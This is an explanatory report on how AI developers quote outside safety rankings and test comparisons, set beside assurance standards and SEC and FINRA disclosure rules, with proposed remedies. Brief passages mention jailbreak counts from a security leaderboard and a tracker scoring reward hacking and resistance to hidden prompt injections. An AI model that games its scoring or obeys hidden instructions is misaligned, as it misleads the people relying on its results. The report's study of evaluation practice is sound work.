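The same difficulty affects comparisons between accounting firms and other providers, such as engineering consultancies. If big companies with complicated operations tend to hire accounting firms, the reports those firms check will contain more errors. Accounting firms could then appear better at finding errors, or worse at preventing them, when the difference is due to their clients.

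An experiment can measure readers' trust more cleanly by giving some people a report with an assurance letter and others the same report without one, then asking how much they believe it. Random assignment rules out differences between companies. But this measures only whether the letter persuades people. If limited assurance raised trust a lot and accuracy only a little, readers could be worse off than if they had stayed sceptical.

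The Gujarat experiment remains the strongest evidence that checking can improve environmental figures. Its auditors took their own measurements, and other teams repeated some of them. By contrast, Ernst & Young's review of Alphabet relied mainly on analysis and questions, and Alphabet was the client. The experiment shows what a well-designed system can achieve, but it provides little evidence of how much an ordinary limited-assurance letter improves a report.

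### New standards, and a shorter EU law

In November 2024, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards used in many countries, issued ISSA 5000, a standard for assurance work on sustainability information. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025). A company that reports by calendar year will first come under it for 2027. In countries that use the board's standards, it replaces two older ones for sustainability work, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance*.

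The standard covers both limited and reasonable assurance, works with any suitable set of reporting rules, and is open to providers who aren't accountants. According to Nuthall's *Technical update*, a companion set of ethics and independence standards takes effect on the same date. An engineering consultancy and an accounting firm could therefore work to the same assurance and ethics standards.

By September 2026, 24 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Japan, had adopted ISSA 5000 or a local equivalent, according to IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*. Adoption doesn't always require companies to get assurance. In China and Japan, for example, the adopted versions apply to voluntary engagements, and rules for mandatory ones are still being prepared. In the United States, the accountants' professional body is bringing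 its own standards closer to ISSA 5000. Ernst & Young used the American standards for Alphabet's letter.

The European Union goes further by requiring assurance from the companies its reporting law covers, but it has cut back that law. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains that the law now covers EU companies only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The first companies to report, on 2024 data, included some with little more than 500 employees. The changes took effect in March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write most of them into national law.

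Limited assurance remains compulsory, and the Commission must adopt a standard for it by 1 July 2027, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). The original law allowed for a later move to reasonable assurance, but the revision removed that option. In November, the Commission began consulting on a version of the international standard adapted for the EU. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* gives the closing date as 18 January 2027.

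In July 2026, the Commission also adopted revised reporting standards that cut the number of compulsory data points by 60% and drop all the optional ones. They will apply from the 2027 financial year unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Mondaq's *EU Commission Adopts Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* adds that companies will have more freedom to omit information and can choose between two ways of deciding which operations count towards their emissions.

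Some of these cuts may help readers, since important figures can be hard to find in a long report. The EU law gives a company less choice than a voluntary engagement does, because the law sets the reporting standards and the minimum level of assurance. But two similar companies can still report different totals if they choose to count different operations. The law also doesn't settle how outside agencies should rate the companies, and those ratings often disagree.

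### What an AI standard could copy

An AI standard could copy the form of Alphabet's letter without settling how to measure safety. The assessor would list every figure it had checked, name the criteria, state the level of assurance and describe the work it did. It would also list the parts of the system card it hadn't checked. That would make it much harder for a developer to describe the whole document as independently assessed when an assessor had reviewed only one chapter.

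Reporting two figures, as Alphabet does for scope 2 emissions, would also work well for AI safety results. Alphabet publishes both because neither is the single correct answer. A standard could require developers to publish a model's failure rate with and without its safeguards, as Anthropic and DeepSeek have done for some tests. It could also require a minimum set of results, so that a developer couldn't leave out a test because its new model did badly on it.

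Other features of sustainability reports depend on agreed units. A megawatt-hour is the same amount of energy in every report, and an auditor can trace it to a meter or a bill. Published factors then convert energy into tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI safety scorecards have no equivalent unit or meter for a "harmless response". Even for AI's environmental effects, where the units already exist, work on common measures is still at an early stage. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, says a standard for assessing these effects is still being prepared.

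An assessor could still give assurance on narrower claims. It could check that Anthropic tested the named version of Fable 5.1, used all the prompts it described and counted failures by its stated rule. If it reran the test and regraded a sample of answers, it could even give reasonable assurance that the harmless response rate was 94.67%. That conclusion would be similar to Ernst & Young's on the 100% renewable figure. It would support the claim that Anthropic had followed its own method, but readers would still have to decide whether that method measured safety.

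Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a material error. In an emissions report, they can judge an error by its share of total emissions. In a safety test, one wrongly graded answer out of thousands would hardly change the failure rate, but if that answer contained working instructions for a weapon, it could matter more than all the others.

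## What is an outside ranking worth when a ranked company quotes it?

An outside ranking looks more trustworthy than a table in a company's own system card, because the company didn't choose which competitors to include or hire the evaluator. But the company still chooses which rankings to quote, and whether to quote its place or its score. It can often find a flattering result, because the main AI rankings measure quite different things.

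### How the main rankings are made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it treats whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

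| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the grades, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also helps directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai came fifth, only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, so the survey alone could have decided fifth place.

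Artificial Analysis, one of the firms that tested Claude Fable 5, ranks models instead of companies. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the Safety Index, which launched on 1 December and combines five sets of tests. The score is an average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first.

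The weight given to refusals can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 95%. If refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for the rest, the second model wins by 93.7 to 89.3. If refusals count for nine tenths, the first wins by 96.1 to 93.2.

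The tests cover subjects such as hacking, child safety and weapons of mass destruction, where almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response often depends on judgement or context. It also postponed deception to a later version, so a model could rank first and still mislead its users.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored what each company had promised in writing and warn that this may differ from what the company does.

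Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, not safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, from the energy used in training to the results of risk tests. A company earns a point for publishing the information, whether or not it is reassuring. According to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company can even earn a point by disclosing that it doesn't know the pay and protections of the workers who produce its training data.

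### First place with a low mark

Anthropic came first in both the Future of Life Institute's index, with a C+, and SaferAI's ratings, with 34%. It could truthfully advertise that two outside bodies ranked it first, though one of them gave it only about a third of the marks. SaferAI's median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic was therefore well ahead of most of the industry but well short of what the industry had shown to be possible. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

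A company can also rank last with a high score. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists results from five tests of refusals and bias for models from six companies. xAI's Grok-4 came last, with an average of 0.84 out of 1. That would look respectable in an advertisement that left out the other five models, which scored between 0.87 and 0.98. A reader who saw only the average would also miss Grok-4's score of 0.40 on one test, HarmBench, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98. Grok-4 scored at least 0.92 on the other four tests.

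Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition of the institute's index to a C in the summer edition. It scored 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If five experts had graded OpenAI in each of the six domains, raising two of those 30 grades by one step would have kept it at a C+.

### The same companies in different orders

Five companies appear in all of the rankings below, and the numbers before the brackets are places among those five only. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on their efforts to avoid catastrophic risks. The SaferAI column uses SaferAI's ratings from July 2025. On that scale, 0% means that a company's framework doesn't mention a practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

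| Company | Future of Life Institute, 2026 (practices) | AI Lab Watch, 2025 (practices) | SaferAI, 2025 (written promises) | Stanford index, 2025 (disclosure) | HELM Safety, 2025 (refusals and bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (C+) | 1 (27%) | 1 (35%) | 1 | 2 (0.97) |
| OpenAI | 2 (C) | 3 (17%) | 2 (33%) | 3 | 1 (0.98) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (C) | 2 (21%) | 4 (20%) | 2 | 3= (0.91) |
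| Meta | 4 (D+) | 4 (5%) | 3 (22%) | 4 | 3= (0.91) |
| xAI | 5 (F) | 5 (3%) | 5 (18%) | 5 | 5 (0.84) |

Anthropic is first in four of the five columns and xAI is last in all five. The order in between depends on what each ranking measures. Meta is level with Google DeepMind on refusals and bias, ahead of it on written promises, and well behind it on practices. Some of the differences may reflect real changes, since the rankings are up to a year apart.

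The differences are larger outside this group. DeepSeek came eighth of nine in the institute's index, four places below Meta, but Wan and colleagues rank it just ahead of Meta on disclosure. IBM came first on disclosure, and no other ranking in the table includes it.

Security tests produce yet other rankings. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI searched four leading models for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 in xAI's Grok 4.5. But the newer Grok 4.7 ranks third on the leaderboard in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, behind two Claude models. xAI could therefore quote a third place for security although the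 institute gave the company an F. Both results could be right, because a company can make its model more resistant to attacks without improving its governance.

Sustainability ratings show how much outside raters can disagree about a company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same companies and found that the correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same thing in different ways, 38% to agencies covering different things, and 6% to agencies weighting those things differently.

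The AI rankings seem to match each other somewhat better. Eight companies appear in both the institute's index and Stanford's, and the correlation between their ranks is about 0.79 if Wan and colleagues list companies in order of score, as they appear to. But eight is a small sample, and this figure compares ranks, whereas the sustainability study compared scores. Weights seem to matter little here too, at least for AI Lab Watch, where weighting the seven categories equally would leave Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same order.

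### How easily can a company come first somewhere?

With enough rankings, even an average company will top one by luck. Suppose nine companies are equally safe and five independent rankings each put one of them first at random. A given company misses first place in any one ranking with probability 8/9, so the chance that it tops at least one is

1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 44%

If five independent rankings each put nine equally safe companies in random order, on average four of the companies could advertise a first place. With ten rankings, each company has a 69% chance of at least one first place. If companies also advertise second and third places, each has an 87% chance of having something to quote from just five rankings.

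A ranking with several parts can give several companies a first place to quote. In the HELM Safety results, OpenAI's model was best on HarmBench, Anthropic's on a test of bias, and Google's on two of the other tests, so three of the six companies could claim a clear first place from a single table. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a similar split in a tracker from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI did best on reward hacking, in which a model games its instructions to get a high score, and Google on resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. In the institute's index, OpenAI led the risk assessment domain, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ there.

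The 44% figure assumes that the rankings are independent, but the real ones draw on each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another and HELM Safety scores in a third. If all five rankings copied one another, the chance would fall to one in nine, or 11%. The true figure for equal companies would be between 11% and 44%.

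Borrowing makes a company less likely to come first by luck, but it also makes repeated first places weaker evidence. Suppose three rankings each covered the same nine equally good companies. The chance that the same company would top all three would be 1 in 81 if the rankings were independent, and certain if they were copies. Anthropic's first places with the institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch probably aren't luck, because its practices and promises are more detailed than most. But they aren't three independent confirmations, because the three bodies share evidence and ideas about good practice.

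### How IBM quotes its rankings

IBM has quoted its results on Stanford's index several times, in varying contexts. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, a product page for its Granite models, states that the company "has achieved the top ranking" on the index. The heading above this claim, "Industry-leading transparency", is accurate, but the page leaves out the score, the year and the fact that a company can earn points for disclosing bad results. A customer comparing products could easily take a ranking on a page about trust, safety and security as evidence that Granite is safe.

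IBM Research's article *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* gives more detail, including IBM's 95% score and its 23-point lead over the next company. IBM earned the praise for disclosure. Its score was the highest in the index's history, and it disclosed six kinds of information that no other company did. The ranking doesn't fully support the headline, because responsible AI also depends on what a company does with its models.

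The article also leaves out how the index team collected the information. The team asked companies to report on themselves, and IBM did. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, the team had to gather the information itself. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and concluded that scores depend a good deal on the effort companies put in. Part of IBM's lead may therefore reflect the effort it put into reporting. This makes the 23-point gap a poor measure of how much more open IBM is in general, though the disclosures are no less useful.

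An earlier announcement shows why a rank should be quoted with its score. When IBM received a certificate for how it manages its AI systems, it cited a "top five rank" on the index and wrote that it had outperformed "nearly all major model developers". The rank evidently comes from the 2024 edition, in which IBM scored 64%, according to Nemko Digital's *The transparency divergence in AI*. The average that year was 58%, so IBM was six points ahead of the average company.

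IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* uses the ranking more appropriately. The article is about documenting the data and design choices behind a model, and it cites IBM's first place as evidence that the company is transparent about them.

On the product page, IBM also quotes GuardBench, a leaderboard for models that screen other models' prompts and answers for harmful content. IBM's screening models hold six of the top ten places. This is evidence that IBM makes good filters, but a Granite model used without one wouldn't benefit. A developer can also fill several places by entering several versions of a model, and IBM doesn't state on the page how many it entered or which company came first.

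A mediocre grade is harder to advertise. When the institute published its winter 2025 edition, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025) quotes statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the quoted passages, OpenAI described its research, safeguards and testing, Google DeepMind described its safety framework, and neither mentioned its grade.

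News reports can also get a ranking wrong. An AFP article carried by NDTV swapped two companies in the summer 2026 index, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. If DeepSeek quoted the article instead of the index, it could accidentally claim a rank three places too high.

### The rankers' own interests

The Future of Life Institute says it wants its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Unlike an auditor that a company hires and can dismiss, the institute has little reason to be generous, and low grades may help its cause. If the experts were too strict with every company by the same amount, the grades would be too low but the ranking would still be right.

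Some indicators depend partly on companies' political views, though, which could affect the ranking. A company gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably oppose such a ban. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute chose the experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh or generous expert changed a company's rank.

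The institute also depends on the companies for information. It can't independently verify what they report and has to assume that their official documents are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. For this edition, it asked the companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator they use. The answers may help the experts judge external testing, but they are also self-reported.

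Artificial Analysis has commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. On its website, it offers AI laboratories private benchmarking and launch support. In a brochure, it promised customers "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A developer could therefore pay the firm for help with a launch and later appear in its Safety Index. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when they charge the bond issuers they rate.

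Some of the firm's investors also have ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis's list of backers includes Adam D'Angelo, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018; Nat Friedman, who went to work for Meta in 2025; and Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The list doesn't give the size of their stakes, and nothing in it suggests they influence scores. But a reader who sees the firm described as independent should know about these ties.

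Industry partners also helped shape the index. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from more than 20 other organisations, some of which develop models. The firm built the first version around the harms that the partners said concerned them most. This is a sensible way to learn what worries business customers, but it gives companies that make or sell AI a say in which failures count.

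The test rules don't obviously favour the partners, however. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models without the filters that a developer might add. It reasons that a determined attacker could remove them. Leaving out a filter can make a large difference, as it did with DeepSeek's two scores for R1, so the rule tends to lower the scores of open-weight models, including any from NVIDIA.

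SaferAI's ties are less well documented. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include the rating method. If the article is right, these ties would matter because Anthropic comes first in SaferAI's ratings. But the article is a second-hand source with some errors. For example, it gives $336 million as the total of another funder's grants to AI safety since 2017 and also as the total of that funder's grants to all causes since 2011. The article also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7, which is some evidence against favouritism. SaferAI publishes its reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so a sceptic can check them.

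The Stanford team disclosed its own possible conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The team had already finalised the scores, and another author reviewed Klyman's contributions independently.

Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV. Mistral releases open-weight models, and three Chinese developers of such models also finished in the bottom half, which gives the objection some support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

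Openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result, though. The Future of Life Institute recommended that the company publish a full safety framework, engage with the most extreme risks and improve its weak scores on safety tests. A developer of open models can do all three. Mistral also didn't do well on disclosure, where openness should help. Its score on Stanford's index fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, to less than a third of its earlier level. IBM, which also offers models that anyone can download, came first.

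## What would make comparisons and quoted rankings more trustworthy?

IBM's product page would mislead fewer people if it added a sentence or two giving the score and year of its top ranking and explaining what the index measures. Stronger remedies take choices away from the publisher and require more work.

### Explaining how the table was made

The least demanding remedy is for the publisher to keep making all the choices but disclose how it chose the rivals, who ran each test and which scores it copied.

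A selection rule is useful only if someone else could apply it and get the same list. "The newest general release from each company that signed the White House accord, as of 1 October" meets that standard, while "leading models" does not. With the more specific rule, readers would also notice if one of the six companies were missing.

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for reports on new models, and two of them concern comparisons. Developers should rerun the rival models under one setup and mark any scores they copied. They should also let outsiders test the model and report what those testers find. The Mistral 7B report met both rules. OLMoE's developers, who also released an open model, ran all the tests themselves but reported no outside evaluation. Türkoğlu scored 40 reports on five items. No report met more than three, and 24 met none. But a developer could follow all seven rules without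 explaining why it chose those models for comparison.

The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests has 28 criteria. A report earns a point for each one it meets and half a point for each one it partly meets. Among other things, the developer has to state which safeguards were on during the test. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information in a separate document, so the test conditions have to be in the report itself. They think it would be fairly simple to extend the standard to other risks. However, the standard's comparisons are mainly with human experts, and no criterion covers how developers choose rival models for comparison.

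Reuel and colleagues take a different approach with Evaluation Cards, which are online records of published test results. Each record shows whether the developer, a third party or both produced the result. The hacking tests that Trajectory Labs ran and Anthropic interpreted would fit the last category. Software fills in most of the fields from existing sources, because evaluators have never widely adopted forms they must complete by hand. The cards also flag missing information, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. But software can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why a developer left a rival out of a comparison.

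Disclosure takes little effort, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. The bigger drawback is the harm to the developer's image, because, as Türkoğlu accepts, a claim marked as untested looks weaker than the same claim with no label. A developer that marks its copied scores could look worse than a competitor that doesn't, which is a good reason to apply the rule to everyone.

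There is little evidence that disclosure changes what publishers do, and Türkoğlu offers none for the seven rules. When US companies had to start publishing the peer groups they use to set executive pay, the bias in those groups didn't fall over the next three years, though a longer study found a later decline. Disclosure may help readers more in AI, because they can't tell whether two safety scores are comparable unless the publisher describes the tests.

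### Committing before the results

A developer can also name its tests and rivals before it knows the results. In the earlier invented example, a publisher that has seen every score can pick four rivals that its 4% model beats. If it has to name four rivals beforehand and can't guess which will do badly, its chance of first place is 2.4%.

Comparisons would also be more trustworthy if developers named their tests in advance. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and the developer runs 20 tests. By luck, the new model would do better on about ten, and the developer could publish only those. If the developer had named ten tests in advance, the new model would be expected to do better on about five.

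Under STREAM, developers must state whether they set their pass marks before or after running a test. They must also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer has registered with an outside party that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Anthropic would have answered thezvi's question about which biology result would have changed its decision on Mythos 5.2 by giving a number like that.

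A registry outside the developer's control needs to record the date of the plan. If the tests are secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan, and release the plan itself later. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. But a developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so the registry would have to count the plans as well as date them.

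The plan also has to specify which version of the model will count, because developers test many unfinished ones. The plan should still let them investigate a danger they discover halfway through, by running an extra test and labeling it as an addition.

McCaslin and colleagues cite advance registration in the social sciences as a precedent, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on AI safety reports. The main weakness of advance registration is that many models' safety scores are already public, so a developer can commit in advance to a list of rivals it knows to be weak.

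### One list for everyone

A fixed list of comparison models prevents developers from choosing their own. A standards body could name ten models every quarter, and each developer would report its own result alongside the results of all ten. If those ten were the rivals in the invented example, the 4% model would rank sixth of 11 in every table, including its own developer's.

Someone would still have to choose the models on the list, and developers would have reasons to lobby over it. The 4% model's developer, for example, would benefit if the list included a few obscure, unsafe models. A poor list can also make a whole industry look better than it is, as one popular low-risk index did for bond funds. The list would also need frequent updates. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and replaced it in November.

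The testing could be expensive too. If 11 developers each tested all 11 models, they would run the same test 121 times, and differences in their methods could still produce different results. A cheaper rule would require only one comparison, such as with the model's direct predecessor, and let the developer add others. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic would then have had to emphasise the drop of 2.27 percentage points from Fable 5 instead of the smaller drop from Opus 5.

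### One tester for every model

A single outside tester would need to run the test only 11 times, and would also take over choosing the rivals, test conditions and grader. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from nine companies this way, using 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks. The items covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

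Emmerson and colleagues gave each model the items as published, then in four altered versions, and finally as part of a simulated job with documents, a chat history and pressure to finish the task. Results on the published wording don't count towards the score, because that wording may be in a model's training data. If every item went through all six forms, the project needed about 7,100 answers per model and 128,000 in total. They list cost as one of the limits on their coverage.

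Even with a single tester, the score depends on how the tester combines the answers. A model that responds safely to four of an item's five scored forms gets 80% for that item if its answers are averaged, but zero if only the worst one counts. Across the 18 models, switching from the average to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points.

Readers can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more harm. The formula is

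score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a capability score and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70, and another has 60 and 30. With w at 0, the first model wins by 80 to 60. With w at 0.5, the second wins by about 65 to 49. Both models' developers could truthfully advertise first place, so anyone who quotes such a score should also give the weight.

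Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still graded responses to items that had no fixed answer or rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places. In a sample check, these graders agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This makes favouritism less likely, but graders can agree well with humans overall and still make errors that affect one company's models more than another's. A human checker also judged that only 83% of the sampled alterations preserved the original harm, so some altered items tested something else.

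Access is another difficulty. Outsiders can usually test only released models, with whatever safeguards the developer applies, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

Developers may also train their models to do well on a known test. Emmerson and colleagues published their code and data, so anyone can check the work, but a developer can also train a model on the same kinds of alterations. A tester can prevent this by keeping its questions secret, but then readers can't inspect them. It could instead publish each set of questions after replacing it. This kind of training may not be a large problem so far, judging by Ho and colleagues' study of capability benchmarks, though that study didn't cover safety scores.

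A good outside test can still mislead readers. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their website, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores didn't represent.

### How US companies must compare their share returns

Other industries already have rules of this kind, though the ones described here don't govern safety claims about AI models. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires all but smaller listed companies to include a graph in their annual report to shareholders showing five years of share returns beside two comparisons.

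SEC rules require many public companies to compare their shareholder returns with two benchmarks. The first is a broad market index, which must be the S&P 500 for companies in that index. The second can be a published industry index or a group of peers "selected in good faith", which the company must name. If the company can't reasonably identify any peers, it can use companies of similar market value, but it has to explain why. An AI developer could similarly compare its model with a fixed list and then with rivals of its own choice.

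A company that changes the index it compares its returns with has to explain why and show its returns against both the old and new indexes. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI developer to switch quietly to an easier comparison. But the company has to show the old index only in the year of the change, so an unflattering comparison can disappear the next year. SEC staff apply the same rule to peer groups that companies choose themselves. They make an exception if a peer has left the industry or if the change results from objective criteria set in advance, and the second exception rewards companies for committing to criteria early.

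The requirement to name peers hasn't guaranteed neutral choices, as Lewellen, Park and Ro found when they studied these comparisons in the 1990s.

In 2022, the SEC introduced a similar rule for reports that compare executives' pay with company performance. Mercer's *A new chapter begins* explains that a company that changes its peer group has to recalculate the figures for every year in the table using the new group, and compare its own return with the old group's. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Pay-Versus-Performance Disclosure Rule* reports that the SEC rejected a looser approach, partly because some companies might then report only the most favourable information.

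On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed relaxing these requirements by dropping the comparison with peers' returns from pay reports, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*. The SEC says in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) that it aims to reduce the burden on companies while keeping the information that matters to investors.

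The share-return graph may be dropped too. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reported in September that the SEC has also proposed abolishing the "glossy" annual report to shareholders. The graph is required only in that report, so it could disappear unless the SEC moves it elsewhere. JD Supra's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure* lists the graph among possible cuts.

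### Rules for quoting a ranking

FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, has had a rule on quoting investment fund rankings since 1994. Under FINRA's *2212. Use of Investment Companies Rankings in Retail Communications*, an advertisement can't suggest that a fund is the best in its category unless it ranks first. The advertisement must prominently state the category, the number of funds in it, the ranking body, the dates and the criteria. The ranking must normally be current to the latest quarter. For most funds, an advertisement that quotes a total-return ranking must also give the fund's one-, five- and ten-year ranks if the fund is old enough, so it can't quote one good year and leave out a worse long-term record.

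The ranking body has to be independent, and the fund can't have hired it to produce the ranking. The category must be a sound basis for judging the fund and can't depend on the fund's size. A fund company can create its own category if it discloses that it did so and uses the ranking body's measurements. The company could still choose a flattering category, but readers would know who chose it.

The rule also bars an advertisement for a single fund from quoting a ranking of the whole fund family unless it prominently shows that fund's own rankings. IBM's Granite page quotes a ranking of IBM as a company. Under a similar rule, IBM would have to add a ranking of Granite itself or remove the claim.

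Under a separate SEC rule, investment advisers can quote a rating they paid for, provided they disclose the payment. They must also say who produced the rating, when, and what period it covers. If the rating relied on a survey, the adviser needs good reason to believe that unfavourable answers were as easy to give as favourable ones.

Advisers don't always comply. The SEC's *Additional Observations Regarding Advisers’ Compliance with the Advisers Act Marketing Rule* (2025) describes advertisements with undated ratings, and others that cited an award for a range of years, including one in which the adviser hadn't received it. Some advisers had paid to be considered for a rating, or to use the rater's logo, without disclosing the payment. Others put the required information behind a link or in small print at the bottom of the page. SEC staff don't say how common these breaches were, or whether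 advertisements had improved since the rule took effect.

If the two US rules applied to AI rankings, the advisers' rule would let a developer quote its rank from Artificial Analysis, which also sells services to AI laboratories, as long as the developer disclosed any payment connected with getting or using the ranking. FINRA's rule would bar the developer from quoting a ranking it had hired the firm to produce.

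The European Union adopted two related laws in 2024. A consumer directive, with a start date of 27 September 2026, bans sustainability labels not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. It also requires services that compare products' environmental features to disclose their method, the products and suppliers they cover, and how they keep the information current. A regulation on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records, with a start date of 2 July 2026, requires raters to get authorisation and publish their methods. It also bars a single legal entity from selling both ratings and consulting. A similar AI law might require a firm like Artificial Analysis to split in two.

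### One boast, rewritten

Suppose an invented company, Alder Labs, advertises its 4% model as "the safest model among its peers". The peers are the rivals that scored 5, 8, 12 and 20%, which are the only others in its price range. To meet rules like these, the company could write:

> Alder 3 complied with 4% of 1,000 harmful requests in a test by the Hartwell Institute in October 2026. This was the lowest rate among the five models priced below $1 per million tokens (the others were Birch 2, Cedar 5, Elm 1 and Larch 4), but Birch 2's rate of 5% is too close for the test to separate the two. Alder 3 ranked sixth among all 11 models tested. Alder Labs used the full list for its comparison last year, and switched to a price group because most of its customers choose by price. It named the group before the test. Hartwell sent each request to every model once, with the developer's normal safeguards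 on. Alder Labs paid Hartwell for the use of Hartwell's logo, but not for the test.

| Change to the claim | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Claims first place only in a stated category, with its size, the date and the measure | FINRA's rule on fund rankings |
| Names the rivals, explains the new comparison and shows the old one | The SEC's rule on share-return graphs |
| States that the company chose the group before the test | Advance commitment, as in STREAM |
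| Gives the test conditions and uses the same ones for every model | STREAM and Türkoğlu's rules |
| Discloses the payment for the logo | The SEC's rule for investment advisers |

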